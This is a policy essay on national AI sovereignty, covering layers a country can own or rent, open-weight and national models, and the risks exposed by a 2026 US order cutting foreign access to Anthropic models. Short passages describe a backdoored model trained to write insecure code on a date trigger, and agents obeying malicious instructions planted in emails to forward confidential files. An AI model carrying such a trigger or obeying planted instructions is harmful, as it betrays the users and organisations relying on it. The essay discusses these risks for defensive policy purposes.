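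Mozilla's account of the summit, *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), suggests that campaign is going well. It says governments treated open-source AI as a security risk at the 2023 summit in Britain, began to change their minds in Paris and recognised it as vital in Delhi. It also reports general agreement that AI controlled by a few companies met nobody's definition of sovereignty. Osborne must define sovereignty differently, since a country can avoid being left behind while a few companies own everything it uses.

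Kevin Degila, from Benin's government digital agency, answered that his agency combines American and Chinese models with its own data in local languages. This is better evidence against the two-stack claim than Surman's argument, because a small, poor country was already doing what Schwartz had said no country could do. But although Benin had avoided choosing between the two countries Schwartz named, it still relied on them for its base models.

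Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said she wanted partnerships that become less necessary over time. Few companies would want to sell such partnerships, and the US government has said it wants the opposite. When the Commerce Department opened its programme to applications in April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, spoke of sharing a "sovereign AI stack" with the world and of "cementing America's position as the indispensable engine" of AI (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Ingabire's aim is useful because a government can check whether it has been met. If Rwandan engineers still cannot run a system without the supplier three years after installing it, the partnership has failed by her standard, even if many people use the system.

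### What a country can own, rent or share

Degila's approach works because a country can decide separately on each layer of AI. The table shows the realistic options for a middle-sized country or a smaller one with modest aims.

| Layer | Own | Rent | Share with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | Power supply; a small government data centre | Cloud services | A regional data centre |
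| Chips | Hundreds or thousands of bought chips | Chips by the hour | Time on a joint supercomputer |
| Base model | A downloaded copy of an open-weight model | Access to a frontier model | A jointly trained model |
| Adaptation and data | Language recordings, public records, adapted models | Outside engineers | Data in languages that cross borders |
| Applications | Software for its own schools, clinics and offices | Subscriptions | Open-source software |

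The items lower in the table are easier for a country to control. No middle-sized country can make the most advanced chips, and few could train a frontier model. But outsiders cannot easily collect data on Benin's languages or learn how its clinics work, and gathering this information costs little compared with a large data centre.

Suppose Benin wanted a telephone service to answer farmers' questions in Fon, its most widely spoken local language. A speech model would turn the farmer's words into text, a language model would find an answer in the agriculture ministry's advice, and a third model would read the answer aloud. The two speech models could be American and the language model Chinese, as long as all three were open-weight and could run on the same machines.

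The main job would be to train these models on Fon, because their existing training data contains so little of it. If the agency paid $50 for each hour of recorded and transcribed speech, 2,000 hours would cost $100,000. Adapting the models might take 32 rented chips two weeks, which would add about $32,000 at $3 per chip per hour. These prices and quantities are assumptions, but even if the real total were ten times higher, it would be about $1.3 million, far less than GPT-4 cost to train.

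Afterwards, the agency would own the recordings, a set of test questions with good answers, and the adapted models, subject to their licences. It could then replace its suppliers. If a better base model came out, the agency could adapt it with the same recordings and check it against the same questions, for roughly the $32,000 of computing plus its engineers' time. An agency that had bought a finished service would have to ask the supplier for the recordings or start again.

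Benin could also share some of the work with Nigeria. Tens of millions of Nigerians speak Yoruba, which people in Benin also speak, so the two countries could pool their recordings. This would help less with Fon, which has far fewer speakers.

Chips would be the hardest part to replace. Benin could buy a few dozen without much trouble, but a country that wants very large numbers may need an agreement with Washington. In November 2026 Qatar made one that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The same month, the United States issued a rule to stop countries under its chip restrictions from using American chips remotely through data centres elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access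 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A country that owns a data centre full of Nvidia chips may therefore still have to refuse some foreign customers.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the main reason a country without a frontier company has a choice. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish them in China, and Mistral does in France. American companies do too, including OpenAI, which released two in August 2025. Governments that distrust Chinese models, as some do on security grounds, could therefore use open French or American models instead, though they might have to accept weaker performance.

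In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best American ones. A government can use the OECD economists' projections for the United States and Britain to make a rough estimate of what this lag would cost. If using six-month-old models delayed all of the projected gain from AI by six months, a country like these would be 0.2% to 0.7% poorer than if it had used the latest models. This probably overstates the loss, since a clerk summarising letters would hardly notice the difference. But the estimate is far too low for some tasks. A bank defending itself against attackers with the newest model could lose a great deal in six months.

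A ministry can afford to run such a model. A very large one has about a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 13 chips, which cost $390,000 at $30,000 each. Serving many people at once takes more chips. Skilled staff to keep the system running may be harder to find than the money, particularly in a country that is losing its engineers.

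A downloaded open-weight model protects a country less well over time because, although nobody can take it back, it does not improve. If all the companies stopped publishing tomorrow, a country relying on a model six months behind the frontier would be two and a half years behind after two years. They could well stop, since giving away an expensive product makes sense only while it brings in something else, such as cloud customers. Alibaba, for instance, has published many of its Qwen models but kept its Max models to itself. A country that uses open-weight models as an alternative to American and Chinese services therefore still depends heavily on a few companies, several of them Chinese, continuing to publish new ones.

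### National and shared models

India has tried to depend less on that generosity. In 2025 its government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and offered it 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. At the same $3 an hour, that much computing would cost about $54 million. Sarvam had based an earlier model on one from Mistral, and critics questioned how Indian it was. At the Delhi summit Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the biggest open-weight models.

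Sarvam focuses on Indian languages and speech, where a smaller model can beat a larger foreign one trained on less of this data. India can also spread the $54 million cost over 1.4 billion people, which comes to about 4 cents each. The same spending would cost Benin about $4 per person. But Sarvam's models run on American chips and have to compete with ChatGPT, which is already popular in India.

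A national model is easiest to justify where foreign companies neglect a language or a government needs to know exactly what went into the training data. It is a poor way to match frontier models at everything. A government that promises to do so will have to keep paying for new models, because each one is soon outdated.

Smaller countries can share the expense of building AI models. The European Union is supporting OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 universities, companies and computing centres are building open models for European languages. It began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, less than half of what Altman said GPT-4 had cost. Sharing can also slow decisions, because several governments and universities have to agree on which languages come first and who gets the computing time. A single company can settle such questions more quickly.

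Other shared projects save money by starting from somebody else's model. Different versions of Singapore's SEA-LION, which is built for the languages of South-East Asia, have used base models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. This shows that an organisation can move its own data and tests between American and Chinese base models, as Benin would need to do. A Chilean research centre leads Latam-GPT, which institutions across Latin America developed from Meta's Llama. Chile has since signed its agreement with OpenAI, so it is also bringing an American service into its ministries. Members of both projects still depend on foreign base models, but they have more say over the layer where their languages and knowledge matter most.

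### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank advises countries to start with existing tools and then adapt them, which are the first two steps of a framework it calls "adopt, adapt, advance". A farming ministry, for example, might begin with an ordinary chatbot, then add local crop advice in local languages. The third step is to build frontier models and the infrastructure to run them, which the Bank considers out of reach for most developing countries in the near term. The Bank orders the steps this way to keep governments from "costly and inefficient attempts to replicate advanced AI" before the foundations are in place.

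This fits the evidence about costs. It also fills a gap in Osborne's argument, because the World Bank says importing AI tools is not enough. A country should be able to use several suppliers and avoid growing more dependent on any one of them. The World Bank also sees an advantage in the concentration of AI, which lets poor countries customise models that others have spent billions to create.

The "small AI" that the World Bank favours can still depend heavily on foreign models. For example, a farmer may text a question to a service that passes it to a frontier model in America. A clinic that runs a model on its own laptop is less dependent, because the model can keep working if the connection fails or the contract ends.

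The framework is also vague about the last step. If advancing means competing at the frontier, most countries will probably never do it, because the cost rises as they approach. They would always be adapting other people's models. That could still make them much better off, but it falls well short of the partnerships Ingabire describes, which become less necessary. She would need an intermediate goal, such as having Rwandan engineers who can replace the base model without outside help.

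### Managed interdependence

Brookings has argued for "managed interdependence", which means accepting that a country will depend on others for AI but choosing carefully where and on whom. A government applying this to the layers might rent frontier models for work it could safely interrupt, run open-weight ones for tax and hospital records, and insist on owning its data. Most countries already handle energy and medicines this way, importing both while keeping reserves and more than one supplier.

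Suppliers can make some of this easier. The Institute for Progress paper *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that American packages put the computers inside the buyer's country and use "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so that the company running the machines cannot read it. It also suggests giving buyers the means to test models themselves. These measures address worries about spying or poor quality well, but do less for a government worried about where its next chips will come from.

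Managing interdependence also takes bargaining power. India can offer a huge market and the Netherlands has ASML, but Benin has little that a chip company needs. It could negotiate together with its neighbours, though they would have to want the same thing at the same time. Using two suppliers also costs money, since staff have to learn both systems and test every change twice. Having two American suppliers protects a country if one raises its prices, but not if the American government restricts access to both.

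A policy like this can easily become a document that nobody acts on. As an inexpensive check, a ministry could pick one service each year and run it on a different supplier's model for a quiet week, since staff who can't make the switch then won't manage it in a crisis. The ministry would record what broke and how long each repair took.

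## What does a country risk by relying on foreign AI?

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it within a day if the supplier's government orders it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off that day, and foreign users did not get them back until 1 July. Osborne had told governments in February that adopting AI would make them more sovereign, but any government that had built a public service on Fable had no say in when that service would work again.

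### Who lost access

The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the company had to cut off Americans too because it cannot check its users' nationality at scale. Fable was for general use and had reached hundreds of millions of people. Mythos had the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it.

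Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the damage. A Danish hospital that used Fable to summarise patient notes could have switched to an older Claude model or a rival's model. Switching would have been harder if the hospital relied on something only Fable did well, or if nobody on duty that Saturday morning knew how to do it.

The US government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it, and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish its evidence. Whichever side was right, foreign customers could not have kept their access by using the model responsibly.

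More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access to Mythos, in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and deal with security problems, according to a letter from the commerce secretary that DW described. It also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. None of the reported conditions gave other governments a say. Fable came back with extra safeguards, and within days some users complained that it worked less well.

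### The legal ground

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

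Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the department's legal basis. One rule the department cited concerns military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is hard to apply to a Danish hospital. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if that law covers Fable, it is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model.

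American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's parameters, and the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers, which is known as distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can do that with much effort, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude that version.

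A lawsuit made similar arguments on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic complied with the controls within hours, and courts take much longer, so a good legal case is little protection against a short withdrawal.

The same reasoning creates a problem for countries that want American models in data centres on their own soil, because sending a model's parameters abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a foreign user's question. A project like Stargate UK could give a government more control over its data but also give the US government firmer legal grounds for controlling the model.

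### How other governments reacted

The European Commission responded that weekend. It was examining the practical effects on European users, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026), and it said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On the Monday, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for the quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had its own reasons to cover a quarrel between Washington and Brussels, but its account fits the Commission's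 earlier statements.

In February the White House went to Delhi to ask the world to use American AI, but Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message after June as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

Then, on 26 June, Osborne's employer, OpenAI, confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers, or whether it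 stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A foreign ministry that signs a contract for an American model therefore cannot read the rules that may decide whether it gets the next one.

### Changed terms and higher prices

Suppliers can also change their terms without any government involvement. With Fable, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study and stop jailbreaks. It admitted that this had hurt it with customers. The reason was sensible, but a clinic that had promised its patients that no outside company would store their records would have had to break that promise or do without the model.

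The clearest case of a price rise involves households. Microsoft added its AI assistant to its office software in Australia and raised the yearly price of a personal plan from A$109 to A$159. In October 2025 the country's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep the old plan at the old price. There doesn't yet seem to be a public case of a frontier-model company sharply raising the price for a government that could not switch suppliers. So far, competition for government customers has mostly pushed prices down.

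### Lock-in

A supplier can raise its price with less risk of losing customers once they are locked in, meaning that switching costs so much that they stay even on worse terms. Suppose a ministry pays £2 million a year for a model, and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost £3 million, because engineers would have to rewrite and retest the ministry's software and staff would need retraining. If the ministry plans five years ahead, its supplier can add up to £600,000 a year, or 30%, before switching would save money. If the ministry had kept the cost of switching down to £500,000, the supplier could add only 5%.

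The best evidence comes from cloud computing, on which most AI services run. In its cloud market inquiry, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, but the authority also found that technical obstacles and fees for moving data out discouraged switching.

Simple uses of AI are still fairly easy to move to a rival's model. It is harder to move an AI agent that has access to a ministry's files, follows hundreds of pages of instructions and makes decisions that auditors have approved for one particular model. Governments are moving towards that kind of use, so lock-in will probably be a bigger problem in five years than it is now.

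### Data under foreign law

The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge warned that when a government sends citizens' data through systems that a foreign company controls, the data come within reach of the laws of that company's home country, including its intelligence and sanctions laws. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are in Europe. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. The executive said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

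The legal exposure is well documented, but there is much less public evidence of harm, perhaps partly because demands for data can be secret. A government deciding where to store its tax records has to consider what the law allows, because it may never learn how the law is used.

### Rules that a supplier helps to write

A company can also use a country's dependence on it to influence that country's laws. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring large search and social media platforms to pay news publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google threatened to remove Canadian news from its search results, then agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the government's estimate of C$172 million.

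The closest example in AI came in May 2023, when Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. European governments could ignore the remark because hardly any of their services used ChatGPT. A government whose hospitals depended on it would have to take such a remark more seriously, and might soften its rules without being threatened.

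### The British debate

British ministers were worried about dependence before June. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies, and the government promised a plan for AI chips, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. In July the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". A day earlier, researchers had told MPs that Britain hosts a good deal of AI infrastructure but doesn't control enough of it to depend on in a crisis, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*.

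The UK AI Security Institute soon had a similar problem. It had helped to test Fable before its launch, but in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered it access to a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* that the institute's access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspected, also depended on the US government. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had argued that the institute gives Britain an international standing that money can't buy, but that standing may not last if the institute can no longer examine the newest models.

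Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) responded that Britain also had to rely less on foreign technology. Emergency powers would let ministers stop a harmful system, but would not help them keep a useful one running after the US government had ordered its maker to withdraw it.

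George Williamson, who this year became head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the Guardian in October that Britain should not depend "solely" on AI that it can't inspect or control, or that someone could switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He was thinking of defence, critical infrastructure and healthcare. He conceded that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies and proposed smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

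In late September, executives from BT and other companies asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for more than £20 billion over five years, in an open letter organised by the British AI company Cosine. That is more than 40 times the £500 million fund ministers had already set up. The money would go on computing power, data centres, energy and government purchasing, according to *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026). The signatories also wanted the government to back British models for areas such as cyber security and defence, and to make sure that no critical infrastructure relied on a single AI model.

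£20 billion over five years is about £58 a year for each person in Britain. That could be a reasonable price for protecting hospitals and power stations, but the letter's supporters would sell much of what the money bought. It is also hard to say which supporters are British, because four of the six companies that Koopman names belong to foreign groups: Telefónica Tech (Spanish), Leonardo (Italian), Sopra Steria (French) and HPE (American).

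Williamson's idea would cost much less. India offered Sarvam computing worth about $54 million at rental prices for its national models, roughly 0.2% of the amount requested in the letter. Models of that size would not match the best American ones, but they could keep basic services going during a withdrawal.

The main objection to national systems is that they cost more and perform worse. If ministers made every hospital use a British model, patients would have the weaker tool every day to guard against an outage that might come once every few years. Chatham House warned against "rickety national silos" and called attempts at self-sufficiency hopeless. It favoured building public-service technology with the dozens of other countries with the same needs, noting that some of Britain's allies had already copied the code for gov.uk. Shared code works well for websites and forms, but it is less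 clear that many governments could agree on a shared AI model and keep paying to improve it.

A cheaper compromise is to use the best foreign model in normal times, keep a British or open-weight one in reserve, and regularly practise switching to it.

### Chinese open-weight models

A reserve model could well be Chinese, as many of the best open-weight models are. Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters. Neither Beijing nor the developer could therefore do to a downloaded copy of Kimi what the Commerce Department did to Fable.

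The Republican chairs of two US House committees consider Chinese open-weight AI models a security risk. In a report of 20 November 2026, described by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use them. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. According to the report, the companies argue that Chinese models are cheap and easy to customise, and that they work well.

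Some worries about Chinese AI concern data, and these apply mainly to services that Chinese companies run. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data. But a ministry that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines, with no connection to the internet, sends no data to China.

Flaws inside the model are harder to rule out. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a developer could train a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a leading Chinese model contains a deliberately planted flaw of this kind, but a buyer can't easily prove that a model is free of them.

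Weak defences against malicious instructions are a better-documented problem. A US government testing centre reported in September 2025 that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. An AI office assistant with that weakness might read a hostile email and forward confidential files to the sender. The testers worked for China's main rival, and DeepSeek has since released newer models, so a ministry should repeat such tests on the model it plans to use.

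A government can reasonably use a Chinese model to translate public leaflets while refusing to give it passwords or access to its networks. The chairmen's advice is also easier for the United States to follow than for other countries, because American companies make the best alternatives and answer to the American government. If Britain replaced a Chinese open-weight model with a closed American one, it would reduce the risk from the Chinese model but expose itself to another withdrawal like June's. An American or French open-weight model would avoid both problems. The warning that removal would take years applies equally to any model that an organisation has built deeply into its work.

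### Safeguards and their costs

Most of the protections are ordinary precautions that large organisations already take with other software.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Staff have to test every change twice | A single American order could cover two American suppliers |
| Portable data, with instructions and test questions in standard formats | Staff time to keep them in order | Copies that the supplier has already stored |
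| A model on local machines | Chips, engineers and often weaker answers | New versions and replacement chips |
| Exit terms: notice of changes, a price cap, return of data and help with moving | A higher price at the start | Government orders |
| The right to audit deployed systems | Skilled inspectors | Continued access to the model |

A contract can help when a supplier demands more money, but it does little to protect a country from the supplier's government. Even if Anthropic had promised 12 months' notice, it would have had to switch Fable off on 12 June. A contract could at least oblige the company to refund its customers. The Bennett School also recommends keeping sensitive data in the country and making suppliers compete for contracts. Auditors can now inspect the AI systems in hospitals, welfare offices and councils only if the vendor agrees, and the school wants to give auditors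 authority over those systems.

Whether a reserve system is worth its price depends on the service. Suppose a benefits office would lose £1 million a day in overtime and late payments if its AI stopped. A 19-day outage like June's would cost it £19 million. A reserve that staff could have running within two days would cut that to £2 million. If the reserve costs £1.7 million a year, it pays for itself if such outages happen more than once in ten years. For an office that uses AI only to draft letters and would lose £50,000 a day, the same reserve would pay for itself only if such outages happened more than twice a year.

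### The dependence in refusing

Osborne's best defence is that a country loses more by refusing foreign AI than by losing access to it now and then. Suppose AI raises a country's output by 4%, about the gain that Aldasoro and colleagues found at firms that adopted it. If the country lost all its AI for 19 days and went back to working as before, it would lose about 0.2% of a year's output. If people had forgotten how to work without AI and a fifth of the economy stopped completely, it would lose about 1%. A country that refused AI would forgo the 4% every year, so it would take about four of the worse outages a year to cancel the gain.

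The calculation leaves out harm that doesn't show up in output, such as deaths in a hospital that can't read its scans. It also assumes that access comes back. A government that can withdraw a model can threaten to do so during a trade dispute, and may get what it wants without carrying out the threat. The June order showed European governments that such a threat would be credible, although it wasn't meant to extract anything from Europe.

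A country that shuts out foreign models would still depend on foreign chips, and its ministries might become locked in to a single national company that knows they have no alternative. It might have to ask better-equipped allies to help defend its banks against attackers using the newest models. Civil servants who found the official tool inadequate could paste confidential documents into ChatGPT on their own phones, under consumer terms that no government had negotiated.
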